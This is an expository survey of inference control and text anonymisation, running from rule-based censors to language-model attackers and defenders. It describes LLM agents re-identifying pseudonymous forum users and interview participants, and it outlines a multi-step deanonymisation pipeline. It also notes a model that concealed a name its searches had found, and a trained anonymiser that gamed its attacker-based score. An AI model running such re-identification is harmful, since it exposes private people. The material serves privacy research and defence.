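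Choosing *k* is difficult. Suppose someone has overheard that Ed is a plumber. This fact can be written as 13 implications, one for each other occupation, such as "if Ed is a clerk, then Ed is a plumber." One overheard remark may therefore count as 13 pieces of knowledge, and no table is safe when *k* is 13. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that some facts need very many implications, and they suggest looking for better units. The owner cannot tell from the data which *k* is right and still has to judge what readers know, although choosing a number is far less work than compiling a list.

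The method also does not answer the company's question of whether the directory reveals Dana's project. It assumes that readers already know everything in the open columns, which here would include each person's site. Under that assumption, the colleague would know Dana's project before the release.

Real readers also don't start by considering every matching equally likely. Most know that some diseases are more common among older people, or occur only in women. *Anonymization with Worst-Case Distribution-Based Background Knowledge* (Wong, Fu and colleagues, 2009) therefore studies the worst case for readers who know how the secret values are distributed.

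### Refusing and lying

Controlled query evaluation checks each answer when a user asks for it, whereas the three methods so far check a release in advance. George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet introduced the approach in 1983 with a system that refuses to answer dangerous questions. Biskup and Bonatti later brought its variants into one framework in *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*.

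The system keeps a log for each user, starting with the prior knowledge the owner has declared for that user, and adds every answer it gives. Before the system answers a question, a component called the censor checks whether the log and the answer together would entail a secret. This prevents users from working out a secret by combining the answers to many harmless-looking questions.

The framework distinguishes two kinds of secret, potential secrets and secrecies. If "Dana works on the chip" is a potential secret, a user may learn that it is false but not that it is true. If it is a secrecy, the user may not learn whether it is true.

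#### Why a refusal can reveal the secret

Suppose that Dana and another employee, Noor, both have red badges, and that the owner has declared that the colleague knows this and knows what the badges mean. Dana works at Site B and Noor at Site A. Whether each of them works on the chip is a potential secret.

The simplest censor refuses only when the true answer would reveal a secret. The colleague asks whether Noor works at Site B, and the system answers "no", which reveals only that Noor does maintenance. The colleague then asks whether Dana works at Site B, and the system refuses. A colleague who knows how the censor works can infer that the answer is "yes", because the system would have given a harmless "no". The refusal therefore reveals that Dana works on the chip.

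A safe censor must therefore decide whether to refuse without regard to the true answer. It checks both "yes" and "no", and refuses if either would reveal a secret. The colleague then gets a refusal for Noor as well as for Dana and learns nothing from either. However, the system also withholds harmless answers, in this case for everyone whose red badge the colleague has seen.

#### Keeping the lies consistent

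A censor can also lie. If the colleague asks whether Dana works at Site B, the censor can answer "no", and the colleague will conclude that she does maintenance at Site A. Lying avoids the suspicion that a refusal could arouse, but the colleague may send Dana's post to the wrong site.

Lies must also stay consistent. Suppose the system confirms that at least one of Dana and Noor works on the chip, without revealing which. If the colleague then asks whether Dana does and the system falsely answers "no", the log entails that Noor works on the chip, which is a potential secret even though it is false here. A censor that only lies must therefore never let a user learn that at least one of the secrets is true. This is impossible for secrecies, because every user knows that Dana either works on the chip or does not, and so knows that one of the two forbidden statements is true.

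A combination of lying and refusal avoids this problem. The censor checks what "yes" and "no" would each reveal in combination with the log:

- If neither would reveal a secret, it gives the true answer.
- If only one would, it gives the other, whether or not that is true.
- If both would, it refuses.

In the second and third cases, the response is the same whatever the truth is, so a user who knows the method learns nothing about the secret. In the example, the system would refuse to say whether Dana works on the chip, because "yes" would reveal her secret and "no" would mean that Noor does. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) adapts lying, refusal and a combination of both to databases that do not contain the answer to every question.

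Owners who publish whole tables can instead leave out rows without saying which. *Designing Private Data-Publishing Settings*, by Lee, Kanza and colleagues, gives the example of a table that lists each employee with the projects of other people in the same department. One row lists John with a project on SQL, and the only other row lists Amy, from the same department, with a project on privacy. If readers know that the table is complete, they can deduce that Amy works on SQL and John on privacy, because there is no one else it could be. If rows may be missing, those projects could belong to employees who do not appear in the table. Leaving out rows only keeps readers from being certain, and a reader who knows that the department has two members can still deduce who does what.

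#### What the owner has to declare

Controlled query evaluation fully protects a secret from a user whose relevant knowledge has all been declared. If the owner has declared the badges, no series of questions lets the colleague deduce that Dana works on the chip. If the owner has not, the censor treats the colleague like any newcomer and gives Dana's site at once. An undeclared fact can also expose a lie. Someone who has met Dana in the canteen at Site B will know the system's answer was false, and may guess why.

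The censor must also assume that users do not compare answers. A newcomer who knows nothing about badges can find out Dana's site and tell the colleague. To prevent this, the system could keep one shared log of everything any user knows or has learned. It would then have to refuse or lie to the newcomer as well, and the directory would be of little use for finding people with red badges.

Each check tests entailment, so no program can perform it for arbitrary first-order knowledge. The owner has to restrict the language or accept a conservative censor. The owner also needs a source for the declared knowledge, usually experts who write it down as rules.

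| Control | Assumption about K | Guarantee | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material-implication test | K is true and does not mention the person concerned | Readers cannot deduce the HIGH value from the LOW values | Objects to coincidences; needs repeating when the data change | Facts about individuals, such as a badge; strong but uncertain inferences |
| Unchanged probabilities | Records are independent, apart from links the owner declares | The release does not change any reader's probabilities for the secret | Rules out totals and many useful views; rejects almost everything if readers know a limit on the number of records | Undeclared links between records |
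| At most *k* implications | Readers know the open columns and up to *k* implications, and otherwise consider all matchings equally likely | No secret value reaches the chosen probability | Coarser groups | Readers who know more than *k* implications or how the secret values are distributed |
| Controlled query evaluation | The owner has declared all relevant knowledge for each user | No series of questions lets a user deduce a secret | Refusals of harmless questions, or false answers | Undeclared facts; users who compare answers |

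## Approximating outside knowledge with experts, the web and language models

A defender who cannot list all of K can approximate it, combine the approximation with a planned release, and look for secrets that can be inferred from the two together. In the 1980s, defenders used rules written by experts. Later they used the web, and more recently language models.

### Rules that experts wrote down

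MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, built prototypes based on the rule base that Thuraisingham had proposed in 1987. Thuraisingham, Ford and colleagues patented a design in *System for multilevel secure database management using a knowledge base* (1994). Its knowledge base holds rules that assign security levels to data, facts about the application, and a record of the answers already given. The controller rewrites each query to leave out forbidden data, then checks the answer before the user sees it. A rule can depend on earlier answers, so salaries might become secret to anyone who has already seen the matching names.

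The patent gives a good reason for checking each query as it arrives. Users keep learning "as the world evolves", and an owner cannot redesign the database every time they learn something. But the controller automatically records only what it has released, and somebody has to enter everything else. Dana's employer could add a rule about red badges at Site B, but the controller would still have no record of who had seen her badge, so it would have to assume that either nobody or everybody had.

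SRI built a tool called DISSECT, which examines a database's design before the database goes into use. According to Ashby and colleagues, it looks mainly for pairs of tables connected by both a HIGH link and a chain of LOW links. Suppose a HIGH table assigns employees to projects, while LOW tables assign employees to rooms and rooms to projects. DISSECT reports the route through the rooms, and a person decides whether it reveals the same information as the HIGH table. DISSECT can then raise the levels of some columns to close the route, using penalties that the designer supplies.

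A designer can give DISSECT some outside knowledge by declaring what columns mean. For example, if the designer declares that "extension" in one table and "desk phone" in another both hold telephone numbers, DISSECT will treat the tables as linked. Ashby and colleagues describe its outside information as limited. DISSECT finds only some deductive channels and misses abductive ones, such as Dana's badge, and probabilistic ones.

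AERIE, a project at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, could hold more outside knowledge. It represents the database, the secrets and knowledge about the field as networks of concepts, and searches them for paths to each secret. But its detector, Merlin, works mainly from functional dependencies between columns, and Ashby and colleagues report that Merlin missed genuine inferences. The team also wrote Genie, a program that simulates a small imaginary world to fill test databases with inferences. Such a test measures how many of the planted inferences a detector finds, but those all come from rules that the researchers had thought of.

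Garvey, of SRI, proposed assigning weights to the LOW facts that users know from elsewhere. The workshop summary in the volume edited by Burns describes his method, weighted abduction, which gives a weight to each fact that a reader would have to assume and to each step of reasoning. If the total weight of reaching the secret is high enough, the owner can treat it as safe. The right weights depend on the reader, however, because Dana's colleague already knows what a red badge means, while a stranger would have to work to find out.

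LouAnna Notargiacomo of MITRE also said at the same workshop that no theory existed for verifying a base of classification rules. Teresa Lunt added that somebody would also have to check the rules against real-world policy. New rules could invalidate a system's earlier security evaluation, so an owner who kept the rules up to date might lose the certificate.

### Searching the web for the missing facts

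The web holds far more knowledge than any team of designers could write down. In *Web-Based Inference Detection*, Staddon, Golle and Zimny (2007) proposed using the web to check documents before release. Their main example is a biography that the FBI published after removing the subject's name. The biography still contained the words "Saudi", "magnate" and "half-brother", and a Google search for those three words returned pages about the bin Laden family.

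They define the problem in general terms. Let C be the documents that the owner wants to release, let R be the public web, and write Con(X) for everything that follows from X. The inferences to look for are

Diff(C, R) = Con(C ∪ R) − (Con(C) ∪ Con(R)).

These follow from the release and the web together but from neither alone, just as Dana's project follows only from the directory and the badge combined. Nobody can compute Con in practice, so the method uses keywords instead:

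1. Pick the most characteristic words in each document. A word scores highly if it appears often in the document but in few documents in a large sample of English.
2. For every combination of these words, up to a chosen size, search the web for pages that contain them all, and keep the top few.
3. Pool those pages and pick out their most characteristic words in the same way.
4. If any of these is on the owner's list of sensitive words, report the combination as a possible leak.
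5. Have a person review each report.

To test whether this could identify people, Staddon and colleagues took the Wikipedia biographies of 234 residents of California and 106 of Illinois, and removed each subject's name. They extracted 20 keywords from each biography, searched for all 20, then the top 19, and so on, and looked for the name in the first three results outside Wikipedia. Ten or fewer keywords were enough to identify almost everyone. Associations helped as much as personal attributes did. A search for "nfl francisco pro" returned nothing about O. J. Simpson on its first page, but adding "nicole goldman" put him in the top three results. These people were easy to identify, since people with Wikipedia biographies tend to appear on many other pages.

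A second experiment looked for words that would reveal a sensitive illness in a medical record. Staddon and colleagues took 30 keywords from Wikipedia's page on sexually transmitted diseases and searched for all 435 pairs. For 70% of the pairs, the top result mentioned such a disease. For pairs of general medical terms the figure was 25%, and the researchers found no meaningful connection in those results, which were mostly lists of medical terms. For alcoholism, the figures were 48% and 9%. The method picked out naltrexone and acamprosate, two drugs prescribed for alcoholism that a clerk might not recognise. It also picked out "transmit" and "infected", which would be pointless to remove from every record.

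Finally, they used the method to improve the FBI's redaction. They first removed place names, dates near September 11, 2001 and the titles of cited articles, then searched for combinations of two to five words. To keep each run to about 1,000 to 1,500 searches, they used the top 50 keywords for pairs but only the top 13 for groups of five. Searching all groups of five from 50 keywords would have taken more than two million searches. Based on the results, they removed "magnate", "Boston" and several numbers that referred to the subject's many siblings. By the time they reached groups of four, only 7% of the reported links reflected a real inference. The method also missed a statement that the subject might be one of 20 children.

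*Web-based Inference Detection*, a talk on the same idea by Chow, Golle and Staddon (2007), calls the web a proxy for all human knowledge, but an incomplete one. *The web as a privacy lab*, by Chow, Fang and colleagues (2010), argues that because web data can expose people, defenders can use it to find breaches before they happen. The web is a much better stand-in for common and specialised knowledge than a rule base, and other people keep it up to date. But a page that contains two words may not connect them, and some inferences need several steps that no single page sets out.

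### A language model as the test reader

A language model can attempt those steps. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online comment whose writer had walked by to see "this left shark thing" live after final exams. The comment contains no place names, so software that masks them would not change it. But the "left shark" was part of the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, and a reader who remembers this can infer where the writer lived.

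Their method, adversarial anonymisation, uses one model to attack a text and another to repair it:

1. The attacking model reads the current draft and tries to infer each attribute that the writer wants to hide, such as age or location.
2. The repairing model receives the draft and these inferences, and rewrites the passages that led to them.
3. The two steps repeat until the attacker can infer nothing, or until the draft has been through a fixed number of rounds.

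Staab and colleagues tested this on 426 profiles of real Reddit comments, with eight attributes to hide. GPT-4, then a leading model, inferred 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments. Microsoft's Azure tool, which masks names and other recognisable identifiers, reduced that share to 66.3%. The new method reduced it to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. With the attacker's feedback, GPT-4 hid more after two rounds than it did after five rounds without it. Fifty study participants also found the rewritten texts more readable than Azure's and closer to the original meaning.

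Several methods build on this loop. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (2024) has the attacker check its guesses against the true value and, if one is right, list the words that revealed it. *IncogniText* (2024) rewrites the text to suggest a chosen value, so that a reader might infer the wrong age or city. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that methods of this kind can destroy a text's usefulness when they run on small local models.

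Small models matter because sending a private draft to an outside company is itself a disclosure. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, therefore train a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, that can run on the writer's own computer. During training it produces eight versions of each text. A frozen copy of the model attacks each version and judges how useful it still is, and training then favours the versions that score above the group's average. The score is

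0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × usefulness,

where privacy = 0.7 × (1 − share of attributes guessed confidently) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence of those guesses). A version fails outright if its usefulness is below 0.55, or if it is less than half or more than twice as long as the original.

The score penalises every confident guess, even a wrong one. When the researchers penalised only correct guesses, the model learned to disguise clues just well enough to mislead its own attacker. A stronger attacker then inferred 43.0% of the attributes in a set of difficult texts, compared with 37.7% under the normal score.

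Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh compared GRASP with other methods, using a larger model, GLM-5, as both attacker and judge. One of these methods, SEAL, trains a small model to imitate rewrites by GPT-4o. They measured usefulness by averaging scores for readability, preserved meaning and freedom from invented content.

| Method | Correct inferences, main set | Usefulness | Correct inferences, difficult set | Usefulness |
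|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Azure | 61.0% | 0.95 | 73.4% | 0.92 |
| Adversarial anonymisation with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.88 | 45.4% | 0.88 |
| SEAL, best balance | 26.2% | 0.79 | 42.0% | 0.80 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.82 | 37.9% | 0.78 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.68 | 33.2% | 0.71 |

The average understates the loss. On the difficult set, GRASP's most private versions score 0.95 for readability but only 0.36 for preserved meaning, and the attacker still infers a third of the attributes.

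Hiding eight attributes may also not be enough to hide who someone is. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, studied interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published without names. They selected 53 in which an earlier attack had identified a likely participant. In their method, AURA, a model first searches the web for other details that could identify the participant and adds them to the usual eight attributes. AURA then runs Staab and colleagues' loop to find which passages need to change and writes several sets of replacements for those passages alone. It chooses the set that best protects privacy, and considers how much content each set preserves only to break ties.

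Three models with web search then tried to identify the participants. To measure how useful the rewritten interviews were, another model checked how many of 4,758 pairs of facts it could recover from them. Each pair combined a fact about a participant's background with one about what they said.

| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Pairs of facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which masks names and other identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
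| Staab and colleagues' method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes only, with GPT-4.1 | 8–14 | 72.7% |
| AURA, with the extra details | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 per token | 4–10 | 59.3% |

With the extra details, AURA protected more people while losing almost no additional content, so the protection depends heavily on what the defender tells the attacking model to look for. The strictest form of differential privacy prevented every identification but left nothing for researchers to use.

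### What a failed guess proves

When a stand-in infers a secret from a draft, the owner has found a leak only if the draft helped. On the difficult set, the attacker inferred people's gender correctly from half of GRASP's most private versions, which is no better than tossing a coin if the two answers are equally common. Staab and colleagues describe a comment about lipstick from which their method had removed every mention of the writer's sex. The attacker still guessed correctly that she was a woman, and they were unsure whether to count this as a failure. If the topic of a draft makes one answer more likely, the topic is a probabilistic channel, and whether it matters depends on the owner's limit. An owner can check whether the draft helped by comparing the model's guesses with and without it.

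A failed guess proves much less than a successful one, because language models can give different answers to the same question and a single failure may be luck. If a model would find the secret in 5% of attempts, one test misses it 95% of the time. Assuming that attempts are independent, the owner needs 59 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Even then, the result applies only to the model, instructions and sources tested.

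One model may identify people whom another misses. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, so they knew the right answer in each case. They then tested several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person. One defence replaced true details with plausible false ones. The best single attacker still identified 57% of the people, and the twelve attackers together identified 69%. Some attackers detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. An owner who tested with only the best attacker would have missed nearly one in five of the people at risk.

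A model may also find the answer without giving it. When Wen and Li instructed the models to protect people's privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview named nobody, yet its searches had returned the right name for 62% of the interviews. An owner who concluded from those answers that the model could not identify anyone would have been badly wrong, so a test has to examine what the model finds as well as what it writes.

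If the owner revises a draft until the stand-in fails, that failure is even weaker evidence, because the revisions may have removed only the clues that this stand-in uses. GRASP's disguised clues are an example. The owner should therefore run a final test with models that were not used in the revision, as Li and colleagues did for some versions of AURA. Staab and colleagues say that passing their test does not guarantee anonymity against an attacker who is more capable or has more background knowledge.

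#### Private facts about people and projects

Suppose Dana's employer gives the staff directory to a strong model with web access and asks which project she works on. No public page explains the badges, so the model fails and the directory passes the test. More attempts or a better model would not help, because the fact is not in any source the model can reach. We cannot tell from Wen and Li's results how common such cases are, since everyone in their study had put personal details online.

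The company could tell the model what the badges mean, but it would then be writing the experts' list again. It could also ask the model which extra facts would complete the inference, much as SRI's abductive method searched for them. The model might suggest badges, parking spaces or shared meetings, including some the designers had not thought of. Somebody would still have to decide which of these facts people know.

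#### Events after training

A model without web access can use only what it learned in training, so it misses anything that happened later. Search supplies much of the missing information. On the unaltered versions of the 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini identified 11% of the people without search and 42% with it. Some of that gain probably came from older facts that the model had not memorised.

But search covers only pages that exist on the day of the test. If the company announces next month that its new chip came from Site B, the unchanged directory will reveal more about Dana. The owner can repeat the test regularly and withdraw the directory if it fails, but people may already have copies.

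#### Stronger models reading the same release

Wen and Li also used records of earlier attacks to train a small model to find and remove identifying passages. With search, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 11% of the people in the redacted interviews. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 50% at its highest reasoning setting. Some of the difference may be due to the models' size rather than their age, but an owner who had relied on the older model would have greatly underestimated the risk.

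Staab and colleagues point out that more capable models are also better at anonymising text, so defences can improve along with attacks. This helps with unpublished texts, but a text that is already public keeps the protection it had when it was released, while the models used to attack it keep improving.

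## What changes when the reader is a language model

Readers of a release can use the same language models that its owners use to test it. Anyone who can open Dana's staff directory can ask an AI assistant what the directory implies about her. The researchers who argued that nobody could account for outside knowledge had in mind human readers, who have a few areas of expertise and limited patience, whereas language models have different limits.

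### Which parts of K a model has

What a reader can infer depends on both the release and K, the reader's outside knowledge, whether the reader is a person or a model. K includes expertise, common knowledge and common sense, as well as stray facts about particular people and places. Models have a great deal of general knowledge. A single model can explain chip design, payroll, aviation and medicine, which hardly any employee could. But models have far fewer of the stray facts, such as the colour of Dana's badge.

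Breadth of knowledge matters most when an inference crosses fields. To narrow down an aircraft's secret destination, a reader has to combine its range and payload with what distant airports can handle. A pilot might know about the aircraft and an airport manager about the runways, and the destination is fairly safe as long as they don't share what they know. It is less safe from a language model, which can draw on some knowledge of both.

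Models also reason in ways that older detection tools mostly did not cover. DISSECT, for example, looked for chains of links between tables. A model can propose several explanations for a few odd facts and judge which is most likely, so it can follow abductive and probabilistic channels as well as deductive ones. With live search, it may also find a public fact it lacks within minutes, even one that appeared after the release.

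Nobody, including the company that trained it, can list all the information a model has absorbed, so defenders still cannot list K. But they can query a model as often as they like, which they could not do with a rival firm's engineers. A defender who wants to certify a release as safe for every reader still has to check it against K, and the next reader may use a different model or know something that is not in any model.

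| What the argument says about K | Human reader | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| It includes expertise | Deep in one or two fields | Broad across most fields |
| It includes stray facts | Whatever the person has seen or heard, such as a badge | Mostly public facts, plus any that users or documents supply |
| It grows after a release | By asking around | By searching the web |
| Nobody can list it | Interviews reach a few readers | Anyone can question the same model repeatedly |
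| Determined readers will put in the effort | Often hours of skilled work | Often minutes and a few dollars |

### An assistant lends its knowledge to every user

Some companies give their staff an assistant that can read internal documents. *Contextual Candour* (2026), a paper on such assistants, points out that controlling access to the source documents is not enough, because the assistants draw conclusions that may not appear in any of them. Suppose Dana's employer installs an assistant that can read only what the person using it may read. The assistant still gives its users new outside knowledge, even though it gives them no new documents.

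Let R be the release, K<sub>user</sub> what the user knows and K<sub>model</sub> what the model knows. As before, Con(X) stands for everything that follows from X. Without the assistant, the user can at most work out Con(R ∪ K<sub>user</sub>). With it, the limit becomes

Con(R ∪ K<sub>user</sub> ∪ K<sub>model</sub>).

This can include conclusions that neither the user nor the model could reach alone, because some need a premise from each.

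For example, suppose the directory also gives job titles, and Dana's is "physical design engineer". Staff know that a fifth of the people at Site B work on the chip, but not who they are. A newcomer in payroll thinks the title is about buildings, so gives Dana a 20% chance of being on the chip project.

The assistant has no information about the colour of Dana's badge or what the colours mean. But it can use the fact that physical design is the stage at which engineers turn a circuit into a layout that a factory can make. Suppose it can also correctly estimate, from its knowledge of the industry, that three in ten people on the chip project have this title, compared with one in 200 of the others at Site B. The title is then 60 times as likely for someone on the project as for someone who isn't, so the odds that Dana is on the project rise from 1:4 to 15:1, or a chance of about 94%.

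The colleague who has seen the red badge still has an advantage, because the badge and the site together make the conclusion certain. But the entry used to be safe to show to the newcomer, who didn't understand the title. With an assistant, the newcomer can now infer Dana's secret without already knowing what the title means.

Much of the older literature has cases in which what users can infer depends on what they already know. In an example by Su and Ozsoyoglu, only users who know that every warship carries the same set of weapons can infer entries above their clearance. If that fact were in a naval reference book, a language model assistant could tell every user. Ashby and colleagues' imaginary technology company, which limits how many employees' degrees one user may see, would now have to set every user's limit as if that user were an engineer, because a clerk with an assistant can get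 a reading of the degrees close to an engineer's.

More knowledge can also make a probabilistic leak smaller, as with the airfield's crew lists, so the owner still has to consider readers who don't use an assistant.

#### Private facts that users supply

An assistant can also connect private facts that different people hold. Suppose a second newcomer has noticed Dana's red badge but doesn't know what the colour means. An assistant that knows only the industry cannot help. It could help if it had access to a visitors' handbook that explains the colours, or if it kept one memory for all staff and the colleague had once mentioned what they mean. Controlled query evaluation had to assume that users do not compare answers, but an assistant with a shared memory would do this for them automatically.

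Even when an assistant keeps a separate memory for each user, that memory can collect a lot of personal information. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 people who each talked to an assistant 80 times. The assistant wrote a summary after every conversation, and a model then tried to infer 24 personal attributes from the summaries. In one version of the experiment, the model got 62% right when the assistant had consulted its earlier summaries during the conversations, and 51% when it had not. With a different model as the assistant, the figures were 66% and 58%. Assistants with memory tended to bring up what they had recorded or guessed about a person, who then confirmed it or did not object.

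Users can learn a secret without looking for one. According to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), model-based agents linked anonymous records to real people even when they hadn't been asked to identify anyone, and did so more often when they had. A newcomer who only wants help with a polite introduction to Dana could therefore receive a draft that mentions the chip.

### What a quiet room reveals

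General knowledge alone can reveal a good deal about a person. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that write routine messages for a user, such as a hotel booking. Each assistant had notes about its user, a few of which pointed to a sensitive fact such as diabetes, pregnancy or financial distress. A second model read only the finished message and offered up to three guesses about the user's private attributes. The researchers counted only cases where the assistant could do the task without the sensitive notes.

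The guessing model's only information about the sender was the message, so any knowledge it added was general. For example, a request for a quiet room away from the elevators suggests insomnia, and a wish to be back before sundown on Friday suggests that the sender is Jewish. These explanations are likely but not proven, as in an abductive channel.

When Huang and colleagues told the assistants not to overshare, three of the five named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases. The guessing model still inferred it in 25.2% of cases for GPT-6.1-Sol, 16.3% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and 16.2% for Sonnet-5.5. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers also ran every assistant without the sensitive notes and subtracted the rate at which the guessing model still named the same fact, so these figures reflect only what the notes added to the message.

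The rates overstate the risk of a single message because a case counted as a leak if any of five drafts revealed the fact. The researchers also told the guessing model to look for private attributes, which a hotel clerk might not do. But a clerk who pastes the message into an AI assistant could get the same guesses.

Removing the name of the condition from the notes made almost no difference to how often the model guessed it. GPT-6.1-Sol's first guess was right in 21.0% of cases when most of the notes named the sensitive fact and in 20.6% when none did. A model can infer diabetes from a note that lists insulin and glucose monitors, even if the note never mentions the disease.

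### Separating knowledge from reasoning

The argument from outside knowledge concerns what readers know, but a stronger model usually knows more and reasons better. To find out how much knowledge contributes, researchers have to vary what a model knows while keeping its reasoning ability the same.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal facts from text. The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and worked out by hand what they could about eight attributes, including age, location and income. They then had nine models read the comments and guess. In one of their examples, the writer complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre.

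GPT-4, the best model in the study, was right 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% of the time within three guesses. The researchers had spent about 112 hours on the labels, and they estimate that models did the work at a hundredth of the cost and 240 times as fast. The accuracy figures cover only attributes that the human labellers had inferred with reasonable certainty. They measure how closely GPT-4 matched careful people, who could also use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, rather than how much a model could infer about a typical user.

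On the same comments, the smallest version of Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66%. The gap could reflect better knowledge, better reasoning or both, and the labellers' difficulty ratings help a little to separate them. Items at level 3 needed careful reasoning, while those at level 4 needed less reasoning but often a web search, for example because they mentioned a local drink. On the five attributes for which the researchers compared both versions of the text, GPT-4 got 84.2% of the level 4 items right without a search engine, compared with 77.9% at level 3. Facts that people had to look up were apparently no obstacle for it, but there were at most 51 items at level 4, so the difference could be due to chance.

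The researchers then used software to mask names, places, events and other identifying details. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 31.6 percentage points at level 4 but only 13.6 at level 3. The software had often removed the details a reader would look up, while clues that required reasoning were more likely to remain.

#### The same model with and without search

Wen and Li make a cleaner comparison by giving the same model the same text with and without web search. Across all 822 of their artificial interviews, three open-weight models, which anyone can download, identified 15–28% of the people without search. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and weaker model, identified 2.8%. With search, the five best set-ups, including two of the three open-weight models, identified 47.0–48.3%.

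The gain must come mainly from what the search found, not from longer reasoning. Kimi K3, one of those two, averaged about 6,100 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per interview without search, but only 3,700 with it.

Wen and Li also checked whether each model searched for the right name before any result mentioned it, which would mean the model had already guessed the name and was using search to confirm it. Kimi K3 did this in 22.4% of all interviews. In another 19.1%, it searched for the name only after a result had mentioned it. When the researchers repeated the test without search, Kimi K3 still identified 81% of the people in the first group but only 25% of those in the second. So roughly half of its successes relied on knowledge already in the model.

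The effect of reasoning is harder to isolate. When Wen and Li raised GPT-5 Mini's reasoning setting from minimal to high, its accuracy rose from 24.8% to 38.7%. But better reasoning also improved its searches, which found the right person in 43.1% of interviews instead of 26.6% and so gave it more outside knowledge. Once the right name was in the search results, models identified the person 91.2% of the time. In these tests, the hard part was finding the missing fact, which supports the earlier researchers' emphasis on outside knowledge.

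Other studies change both the model and its use of reasoning at once. Kaneko and colleagues gave their summaries to two stronger models, which inferred more than the original ones. However, the researchers had turned on reasoning only for the stronger models, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects.

### What follows and what people work out

Denning and Morgenstern conceded that their INFER measure ignores the effort of reasoning. In practice, many secrets have depended on nobody bothering to work out what a release implies. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) call this protection "practical obscurity" in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. People who post under a pseudonym have assumed that a determined investigator might identify them, but that nobody would go to the trouble for an ordinary user.

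To test this assumption, they took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, and the same work could take a human investigator hours.

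A second experiment did without web search. The researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts:

1. A model summarises what each account's posts reveal about its owner.
2. A program converts the summaries into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
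3. A cheap model picks the most likely of the 100 or declines to choose.
4. A stronger model checks the chosen pair and gives a confidence score.

The attacker can then ignore matches below a confidence threshold. The table shows how many of the 987 people each method finds when the attacker sets the threshold so that 90% or 99% of the remaining matches are right.

| Method | Found, with 90% of matches right | Found, with 99% of matches right |
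|---|---|---|
| Classical matching on 332 attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings and models, low reasoning | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Embeddings and models, high reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The comparison puts the classical method at a disadvantage, because researchers developed it for film ratings, not for facts that first have to be extracted from prose. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* returns to the original problem, a set of ratings that Netflix had published without names. In the version with the least information about each person, agents identified 79.2% of people and the classical method identified 56.0%. Models therefore also helped on data that suited the older method, but their advantage was much smaller. Their largest contribution is making ordinary writing usable as evidence.

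A skilled investigator would recognise the same clues as the models Lermen and colleagues used, but would need far more time. With a model, inferences of this kind cost a few dollars per person, which narrows the gap between what follows from the available information and what someone actually works out. Some gap remains, since even the best version of the method missed nearly half of the people, and the test covered only people who had chosen to link their accounts publicly. Models have not narrowed the gap for problems that require trying an astronomical number of possibilities, such as decrypting a well-encrypted text.

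The researchers could not determine exactly how much of this is due to knowledge. In the first experiment, they could not see how the web search worked, so they could not separate its contribution from the agent's. In the second, the models may have memorised some of the posts during training. The researchers argue that memory alone cannot explain the results, because the models found more people at the strictest setting when they reasoned more.

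Bhavani Thuraisingham described an earlier version of this change in the early 2000s, writing that data-mining tools let even naive users deduce secrets from a database, which had previously required fairly sophisticated reasoning. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks from language models, likewise argues that they make sophisticated inference available to many more people. A data-mining tool needed a database to search for patterns, whereas a language model can start from a single comment about a hook turn.

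### Wrong names and missing traces

Models often fail to identify people, and some of the best-known success rates come from people who are easy to identify. Wen and Li built their artificial interviews from the public profiles of people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. When they tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, they confirmed a match across repeated runs for only 43, or 3.4%. Even those matches may be wrong, since the true names are not public. A stronger model might find more, because theirs was fairly small, but 3.4% is probably a better guide to real interviews like these than 48%.

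People are much easier to identify when they have left more information in public. Counting only confident answers, the set-ups that Wen and Li tested identified 51% of the professors on average but only 6% of the actors. A professor's university, field and publications together often identify one person, while a whole cast shares a film credit. Lermen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them. With 90% of matches correct, they matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

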